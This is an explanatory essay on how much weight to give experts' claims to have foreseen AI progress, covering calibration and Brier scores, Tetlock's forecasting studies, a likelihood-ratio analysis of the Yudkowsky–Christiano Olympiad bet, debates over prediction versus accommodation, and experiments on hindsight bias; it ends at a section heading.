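# Using an Expert's Past Predictions as Evidence About AI Progress

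## What is being claimed when someone says they predicted AI progress

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence often say that they, or an expert they trust, foresaw what has already happened, and so their view of what comes next should be believed. A retrospective prediction claim is a statement, made after an event, that someone saw the event coming. Both believers in fast AI progress and sceptics make such claims.

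Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made such a claim in November 2026, as technology shares were falling. He wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that he had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. The claim rests on an article from that month, *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* By his account, his next article argued that companies training similar systems on similar data would find no lasting technical advantage, so OpenAI would lose its lead and price wars would eat up the profits. He now points to lower prices, stiffer competition and elusive profits, but concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

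### Three conclusions from one claim

A reader who accepts that Marcus was right in 2023 may draw any of three conclusions. The first is that Marcus forecasts well. The second is that his model of AI progress is right, meaning his general account of what drives AI capabilities and how fast they will grow, from which particular predictions should follow. The third is that the reader should believe his next forecast, which in November 2026 was that the investment boom might be near its end. In conversation, people tend to express all three as "he was right" and switch between them without noticing, but each can be true without the others.

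Suppose an AI system passes a difficult medical exam in December, as three people predicted. Ana extended the trend in earlier exam scores. She forecasts hundreds of questions a year and her probabilities hold up, but she has no model of why scores rise. She deserves little trust on whether hospitals will hire fewer doctors, because she has no trend to extend for that question. Ben understands exactly why scores rise, but he keeps misjudging how fast companies can build data centres, so he usually gets dates wrong and was lucky with the exam. His next dated forecast is worth little. Chloe has a bad record and a confused theory, but she should be believed when she says that an AI company will release a new model on Tuesday, because her brother works there and told her.

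Real predictions can also be right in one part and wrong in another. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, forecast in 2016 that computers would take over the work of radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he said that around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans had federal approval, so he was partly right about the machines. He was wrong about the profession, and he gave two reasons. Cheaper and faster reading had led to more scans, not fewer radiologists, and he had based his picture of a radiologist on one former student, who interpreted scans all day and never talked to anyone.

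Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, found a similar split in his own record. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, extra computation when a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the drivers have kept working so far, but that his numerical forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Todd also reports that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI more than AI experts did, so their skill on one subject did not ensure good forecasts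 on another.

Economists know that a theory can be correct about what causes what and still give little help in forecasting the next quarter, because so many other shocks intervene. When *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) described how badly experts predict, the finance professor John Cochrane replied with the example of Milton Friedman. In 1968 Friedman argued from simple theory that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down, and he was right, though he never produced a quarterly inflation forecast.

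### Putting numbers on a forecast

Any of these conclusions requires a prediction that could have failed. Marcus warned that generative AI *might* turn out to be a dud. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. The speaker can therefore take credit if the event happens and deny any error if it doesn't. A probability forecast prevents this by attaching a number to an event, such as a 70% chance that a particular company will report an annual loss for 2027.

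A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a rule that the forecaster sets in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean. The word "dud" fails this test because people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it counts as one. By Marcus's own figures, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion when it listed its shares and might now get $1.5 trillion. Some readers will call that a bubble bursting, even though the lower figure would still make Anthropic one of the most valuable companies in the world.

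Optimists fail the test as well. The investor Nathan Benaich closes the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, but Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define it. Lee contrasts the report with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, whose definition requires an AI to beat a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Benaich and the panel may really disagree by 23 years, or much of the gap may come from what they mean by AGI. Jensen Huang, as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, even said that AGI had already arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

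Once a person has made many clear forecasts, we can measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Things that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, which Gardner and Tetlock attribute to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick feedback. A single forecast cannot show calibration, because even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 30% of them don't happen.

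Good forecasters need to discriminate as well as be calibrated, giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A person's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

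The table compares three people who forecast the same ten events. Each person uses a single probability for all ten, and seven of the events happen.

| Stated probability | Score on each event that happens | Score on each event that does not | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The person who said 95% scores best on each of the seven hits but worst overall, behind even the person who said 50% every time. Anyone who heard only about the hits would rank the three forecasters in the wrong order.

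Under this rule, forecasters can expect a worse score if they overstate or understate their confidence. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. The rule penalizes confident errors heavily. For example, Todd put a 7% chance on AI solving a mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, by December 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and he calls his estimate "woefully off". If that solution stands, the forecast scores (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, where the worst possible score is 1.

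### Tetlock's study of political experts

The demand that experts be scored this way owes much to one study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He spent about two decades collecting predictions from people who worked on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, explains that such scoring is needed because each side in a political argument insists on scoring its own performance. When the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the war replied that the weapons would still appear, and others that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

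Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10, so they worked as rough probabilities. One question might ask whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Tetlock promised anonymity because the professionals were wary of taking part. Once the outcomes were known, he scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.

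The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Years of experience made no clear difference, nor did working on one's own specialism. Style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed the terms "foxes" and "hedgehogs" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: foxes draw on many sources and doubt themselves, while hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere with confidence. The foxes forecast better. (Cochrane's praise of Friedman was a defence of hedgehogs, who he thought do better when the question is what a policy will cause.)

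Popular accounts summarized these findings as showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues write that the study did not show this. The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. He argues that Tetlock left out easy questions that experts would have answered well, and made random guessing more accurate by sorting the possible answers into sensible categories. He adds that the only laypeople in the study, a group of Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than the experts. These are fair points against contempt for experts, but they do not show that credentials alone make an expert's forecast credible.

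The 2005 study also did not test how well people can forecast when they try their hardest. The US intelligence community ran an open forecasting tournament from 2011, and Tetlock's team picked the top 2% of its forecasters each year and put them to work together as the original superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues found that their performance did not fall back towards the average from one year to the next, although some experts had expected their luck to run out. If forecasting success were mostly luck, we could learn little about a person's next forecast from their track record, meaning the full set of their gradable predictions with outcomes, misses included. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that Preseen, a start-up that builds AI forecasters, was trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use.

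### Why AI makes the problem sharper

Most of Tetlock's questions resolved within five years, but the most important claims about AI have not yet resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a score for predicting it. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a named test by a given year, but badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence. AI researchers know the subject but lack practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how to weigh one group against the other.

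Older forecasts do not help much. The same paper cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises on many subjects and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

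So people use past predictions on smaller questions instead. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania reports the usual argument that we should take AI insiders seriously because they have been right about so much. He agrees that they correctly predicted AI's very fast improvement, but he thinks predicting that AI will transform the world is different, and he sees little sign of the growth or job losses that a transformation would bring.

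Some people count a prediction as correct before its outcome is known. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long named 2029 as the year in which AI will equal human intelligence, and in May 2026 the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ wrote in *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;* that his forecast seemed to be coming true with mathematical precision. Marcus did the same with a prediction that something would not happen. In March 2026, he wrote in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that his newsletter had always held that scaling, the practice of building ever larger models with more data and computing power, would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". But someone who expected scaling to produce AGI in 2029 would also have expected no AGI by March 2026.

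Marcus and Kurzweil are two of seven people whose records often come up in these arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. He expects a fast takeoff, meaning that AI will pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects a smoother takeoff, and in 2021 he and Yudkowsky looked for near-term questions on which their predictions would differ. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against Yudkowsky's fast takeoff years earlier, and he thinks it should be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet.

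Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote a year-by-year forecast in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". He later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded its predictions for 2025 themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

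Testing an expert's claim to have predicted AI progress starts with working out how much a correct prediction should count. An event supports a view only to the extent that the view made the event more probable than rival views did, which the likelihood ratio measures. The next requirement is a statement dated before the event, because hindsight bias makes outcomes look more foreseeable than they were. Someone then chooses which statements and forecasters to count, ideally without yet knowing how the predictions turned out. The predictions are graded, using resolution criteria where they exist, and the grades are compared with a baseline, meaning what a simple method or other informed people would have predicted at the same date. Only then is there a basis for inferring anything from the record about the expert's wider view of AI.

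## How much a correct prediction should change your mind

Suppose two people disagree about how AI works. If the first is right, a new system has an 80% chance of passing a law exam this year, and if the second is right, it has a 20% chance. A reader who thinks they are equally likely to be right can picture 200 possible worlds, with the first person right in 100 and the second right in the other 100. The system passes in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If it does pass, the real world must be one of those 100, and the first person is right in 80 of them. The odds have gone from even to 4 to 1 in the first person's favor.

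The same reasoning works for any starting odds. Write P(A) for the probability that view A is right before the event, P(E | A) for the probability of the event E if A is right, and P(A | E) for the probability of A once E has happened. The probability that A is right and E also happens equals P(A) × P(E | A), and it equals P(E) × P(A | E) as well. The same holds for a rival view B. If we divide the equation for A by the one for B, P(E) cancels:

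P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event under one view divided by its probability under the other.

Many correct predictions should barely change your mind, because their ratio is close to 1. For example, almost everyone in 2024 correctly expected AI models to get better test scores in 2025. If optimists gave that event a 99% chance and sceptics gave it 95%, the ratio is 1.04, and a reader who was 50% confident in the optimists' view should move to 51%. If scores had stalled, the ratio would have been 5 to 1 in the sceptics' favour, because they gave that outcome 5% and the optimists gave it 1%. An expert who makes a safe prediction can therefore lose much more credibility if it fails than they can gain if it comes true.

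### The Olympiad forecasts

To apply the rule to a real dispute, we need probabilities from both sides for the same event. People who argue about AI rarely provide them, but Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a contest in which school students work on six very hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

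In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed AI's chances of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put 8% on an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 winning gold at it under the contest's time limits, and 4% on an AI solving the single hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

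In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, whose answers three former medallists had graded.

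In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano had listed his conditions for conceding. The answers had to be fully correct, with no partial credit. The company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. These conditions matter because a team that would struggle to win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold with more time or a choice of answers to submit, as the mathematician Terence Tao warned in remarks quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The Olympiad checked Google's answers but not how its system had produced them. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

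The likelihood ratio is 16% divided by 8%, or 2. If there had been no gold by the end of 2025, it would have been 84% divided by 92%, or about 0.91. The table shows how each result changes the probability that Yudkowsky was the better guide, assuming one of the two was.

| Starting odds, Yudkowsky to Christiano | Starting probability for Yudkowsky | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
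| 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 95% | 89% |

Someone who thought Christiano nine times as likely as Yudkowsky to be the better guide should still prefer him after the gold, by 9 to 2. Putting Yudkowsky ahead would take four independent results of this strength, counting the gold. Christiano expressed the same calculation in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if there was a gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if there wasn't. He added that such updates are slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

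Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought AI was unlikely to win gold. Yudkowsky gave it about one chance in six, so it is misleading to say he predicted it. He would have lost money if he had bet against it at even odds. The result still favours him over Christiano, who thought a gold even less likely.

The ratio of 2 also depends on both numbers referring to the same event. Yudkowsky at one point spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which is a looser condition than a system built before the July contest. Christiano later said on the Manifold page that he might have given 10% if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems. If Yudkowsky's 16% was for something like that, the proper comparison is 16% to 10%, a ratio of 1.6.

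Christiano's other forecast, about the hardest problem, held up in 2025, when neither company's model solved problem six. But he gets no credit relative to Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for it. The same goes for 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard after two to three days of computation. Christiano had said in advance that silver would not surprise him and that Yudkowsky would get no credit for it unless he made a prediction.

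The likelihood ratio depends on which hypotheses you compare. Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Going from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies a ratio of 2. Going from 30% to 50% implies a ratio of about 2.3, so he thought a gold was a little over twice as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't.

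Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal meant less than that. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything AI had managed, so a slightly different set of problems would have taught us more. This is a good reason to doubt that the medal revealed a new ability. But Yudkowsky should still get his factor of 2, because both men knew that the problems might happen to be easy for machines. Christiano's 8% came largely from that possibility. He mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would win in a year when four solved problems were enough, whereas the actual winner was a language model in a year that required five.

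### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

After the result, others argued that it should not have surprised anyone. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's o3 model could do 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The argument adds three months for the time since o3's release and six more because companies have better models than they release. It then assumes that the task length doubles every three months in mathematics, compared with every four months in machine learning. Nine months therefore allows three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160, which is more than the 90 minutes contestants have for each problem.

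If we keep the four-month doubling time, the estimate is 95 minutes, just above the threshold. If we drop the six-month allowance, the estimate is 40 minutes at the faster rate and 34 at the slower one, and the method predicts failure. Each assumption is reasonable, but the author chose them when the result was already known. A reply objected that the phrase "was predictable" raised the suspicion that the assumptions had been adjusted after the fact.

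Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for fitting a theory to facts already known. Since the nineteenth century, they have argued about whether a theory gains more support from predicting facts than from accommodating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The two sides are closer now. According to the survey *State of the field*, defenders of prediction largely agree that facts a theory was built to fit can still support it, and they claim only that predicted facts support it more.

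*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gives the best-known argument that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when it was predicted in advance. In its example, someone tosses a coin 99 times. A man who has watched every toss reads back the results, which look random, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. We would give him a 50% chance of being right. A woman who wrote down all 100 results before the first toss, and has been right 99 times, also says heads. Most people would be nearly certain that she is right, although both have given the same list and the same 99 tosses agree with it.

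The odds rule explains the difference. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or less than one in 10²⁹. Even if we had put the chance that anybody could foresee coin tosses at one in a billion, her success makes it overwhelmingly likely that she can. The man's list would have matched the tosses whether or not he had that ability, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Maher finds the same pattern in the history of chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleyev used gaps in his periodic table of 62 elements to describe three undiscovered elements. Chemists were sceptical until two of them were found. They then came to expect the third, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal before it was found. Two more elements added little data to the existing 62, so Maher concludes that the successes impressed chemists because they were predictions. They showed that looking for patterns among the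 elements worked, though many had thought it no better than chance.

Roger White makes a similar argument by comparing a theorist to an archer. A bullseye is evidence of the archer's skill if the target was there before the arrow landed, but not if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards. White adds that this remains true even for someone who knows all the scientific evidence, because nobody can fully see how reliable a theorist's judgement is.

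In both arguments, success raises our trust in the theory only by first raising our trust in the person or the method. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, gives an example in which trust in the person rises much more than trust in any theory. A self-described psychic who has never met you makes a long list of precise predictions about your life, and they all come true. You would start to take her clairvoyance seriously, but you would still have no idea how it worked. Ana, who forecast exam scores well without knowing why they rose, was in a similar position.

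Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the problem in the theory itself. Real data contain random error. If we have ten yearly scores on an AI test, a straight line will miss most of them by a little, while a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten exactly. But the curve then fits the random errors along with the trend, which is called overfitting, and it may be wildly wrong about year eleven. A theory that predicts new data well probably does not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when people fail to guard against overfitting. One way to guard against it is to fit the line to the first seven scores and then check it against the last three.

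Others argue that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other good reasons for it, and that those reasons, rather than the timing, make it more credible. In his view, if the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing. Deborah Mayo gives a simple example of harmless accommodation, in which a teacher calculates her class's average exam score and then reports it. Her claim comes entirely from the data, and the data support it as strongly as they could support any claim.

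John Worrall has the most developed version of this view. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence counts. For Worrall, it matters whether the fact was needed to set a value that the theory left open. Suppose someone believes that AI ability grows exponentially. Some exponential curve passes through any two rising measurements, so the first two only set the doubling time and can't support the belief that growth is exponential. A third measurement could miss the curve, so it does support that belief if it fits. It doesn't matter whether we took the third measurement last year or will take it tomorrow.

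I think Worrall is right when we have the whole theory in front of us and know how its author arrived at it.

Marc Lange showed that if the 99 tosses in Maher's coin example strictly alternate between heads and tails, we trust the man who watched them about as much as the woman who predicted them, because we can see the pattern ourselves. Similarly, when a trend in AI scores is steady and public, someone who draws the trend line today can extend it about as well as someone who drew it five years ago.

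Whether a prediction came before the data matters more when we can't see how many other theories the author tried. Mayo discusses a study that compared many kinds of infant training with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and a researcher who reported only those would mislead readers, who couldn't tell how many comparisons had been made. The same problem arises when someone tries six curves before choosing an exponential one. If the prediction is dated, we know the curve wasn't chosen to fit data that arrived later. Most AI experts also rely heavily on judgement they have never written down, so Maher's and White's arguments apply more strongly to them than to a chemist with a published table.

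A new theory can still get support from old facts, although a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980 seems to imply otherwise. If we already know a fact, its probability is 1, and the usual formula gives P(H | E) = P(H), so the fact can't raise the probability of any hypothesis. Colin Howson's answer was to use the probabilities we would have had without knowing the fact. Someone who proposes a new model of AI progress in December 2026 can therefore count the Olympiad gold in its favour, by estimating how probable the model would have made it. The practical difficulty is that this estimate comes from someone who knows the answer and would like the model to do well, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote down their 16% and 8% more than three years before the result.

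### Did the prediction come from the model?

Even a clear, dated and surprising prediction supports a model of AI progress only if it follows from that model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the planets, which sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. If the Earth and the planets all circle the sun, a planet must appear to do this whenever the Earth overtakes it or it overtakes the Earth. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could also account for the backward motion, but only by adding extra circles and adjusting them until they fitted. The motion was therefore much stronger evidence that the Earth moves than that it stands still.

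A good test of this connection is whether the same model could have produced the opposite prediction. Yudkowsky's model of a fast takeoff is consistent with a gold medal in 2025, but it would also have been consistent with AI remaining poor at mathematics until shortly before the takeoff. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky compared the language models of the time to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations and is still almost worthless. Someone could have reasoned from that comparison to a forecast of no gold by 2025 without changing the model.

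Christiano's model does no better on this test. He expects smooth progress in fields where many people invest heavily, but before the result he wrote that theorem proving was not such a field and had almost no trend to extend, so a sudden jump there would hardly count against his model. He did accept that a gold medal would suggest his own forecasts were too confident. That would lend some support to Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict, which is a much more modest claim than a theory of takeoff.

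Each man had complained about this problem in the other's view. Christiano said that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about how AI would differ from earlier technologies. When they discussed Go, the board game at which DeepMind's programs had overtaken the best humans, Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs search through the past for a measure that makes a surprise look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of Go programs dated from 2014, before the breakthrough. To his credit, he also accepted evidence against his own view, raising his estimate of how far ahead of trend DeepMind had been from about five years to about ten as they talked.

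It also helps to ask whether the person used their model of AI progress to make the prediction at all. Apparently neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano did in the Olympiad case. Yudkowsky had seen a public forecast of about 8% and doubled it. Christiano, who had competed at the Olympiad, began with a snap judgement, then looked at old problems and medal thresholds and raised his number within a week. He later said the change was "not really about AI forecasting", since no AI had improved in that week. He had overestimated how hard the problems were, as people often do in their own field.

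Some readers thought that doubling Yudkowsky's odds was far too much. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* proposed multiplying them by about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while people care about whose model is right.

The evidence weakens quickly when the connection between the models and the forecasts is weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the two numbers came from the two models, and that otherwise they were guesses and the chance of a gold was 12% whichever model was right. Then the probability of a gold is 13% under Yudkowsky's model (a quarter of 16% plus three quarters of 12%) and 11% under Christiano's, a ratio of about 1.2. With a 10% chance of a real connection, the ratio is about 1.07, close to the commenter's figure.

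Other questions would have told Yudkowsky and Christiano more about their disagreement than the Olympiad did. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. This follows from their models, because a gradual takeoff should pass through a period of very fast growth, while Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it is powerful enough to bypass it. Christiano offered a 25% probability of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but the answer may come too late to be useful. They settled on the Olympiad because it would resolve soon.

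### Luck in a large crowd

A run of correct predictions can also come from luck if enough people are making them. Suppose 1,000 people each guess the answers to five independent questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five right is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 31 people will have a perfect record without knowing anything about the subject. Anyone who looks for an expert after the results are in will find these people first.

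Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are truly skilled and get each call right 90% of the time. After five calls, about six of them will have perfect records, along with about 31 of the 990 guessers. The likelihood ratio for a perfect record is 19 to 1 in favour of skill, but the starting odds were 1 to 99, so a person with five out of five has only a 16% chance of being skilled. After ten calls out of ten, the chance is 78%. This objection doesn't apply to Maher's coin predictor, because no crowd in history has been large enough to produce 99 correct tosses by luck.

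These figures assume that the predictions are independent, and predictions about AI often aren't. Someone who said in 2021 that AI would soon be good at mathematics, coding, essays, exams and pictures may have made only one prediction, that progress would be fast, and been counted right five times for it. If the five predictions are either all right or all wrong, 500 of the 1,000 guessers will have a perfect record.

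## Why memory cannot stand in for a record

To work out how much a correct prediction should count, we need to know how likely someone thought the event was before it happened. People usually estimate this from memory, and often do so for others too, as when they say that nobody saw a breakthrough coming. Psychologists have tested such memories since the 1970s and found that hindsight bias distorts them. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was or how well it was foreseen.

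### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975. In the first, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought well in mountains where the British struggled to find them.

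The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group had read only the account. Each of the other four had also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, so three of those four got a false ending. The table shows the average estimates from one run, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read this ending |
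|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

All four groups rated the ending they had been told as more likely than the uninformed students did. Fischhoff repeated the test with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

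The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 from students who read no ending and 4.1 from those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight is convincing because people who know how a story ends can point to real evidence that it would end that way.

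Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise a probability. If you draw a blue ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, you should raise your estimate of how many blue balls it holds. But the draw is no reason to change your view of what you would have said before it. In his second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, so the instruction to ignore it hardly helped.

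In the third experiment, students who had read an ending guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. On average, they overestimated the probability those students gave to the reported outcome by 8.7 points. Someone who says that "everyone knew" AI would soon be able to write software is making the same kind of guess.

### Remembering one's own forecasts

People who made an actual forecast might do better, because they have something to remember. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen*, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each visit, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Nobody told the students that there would be a memory test.

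The students filled in the same questionnaire again between two weeks and several months after the visits. Their instructions were to give the same probabilities as before, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then marked which events they thought had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

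The changes could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. By that line, a student who had given a 20% chance to an event that then happened would remember giving about 61%. Some points on the line are based on five answers or fewer, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

The students could not have graded their forecasts accurately from these memories. They had originally given some events a probability of 0%, and they later reported that a tenth of those events had happened. But of the events they remembered giving a probability below 30%, hardly any had happened. A student who checked their calibration from memory would have concluded that the visits had brought almost no big surprises, and would have had no reason to forecast more cautiously next time.

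Other students had missed the first session, so they estimated what they would have said before the visits. More than 60% of them showed the bias, about the same share as among students who had made real forecasts. So making a forecast seems to give little protection against the bias unless you go back and read it.

Experts make the same mistake about their own subjects. In 1988, during the study that became *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. After the party lost it, Tetlock asked the experts to recall their estimates. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the remembered figures were 31 percentage points too high on average. One expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

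### How strong the effect is, and what it consists of

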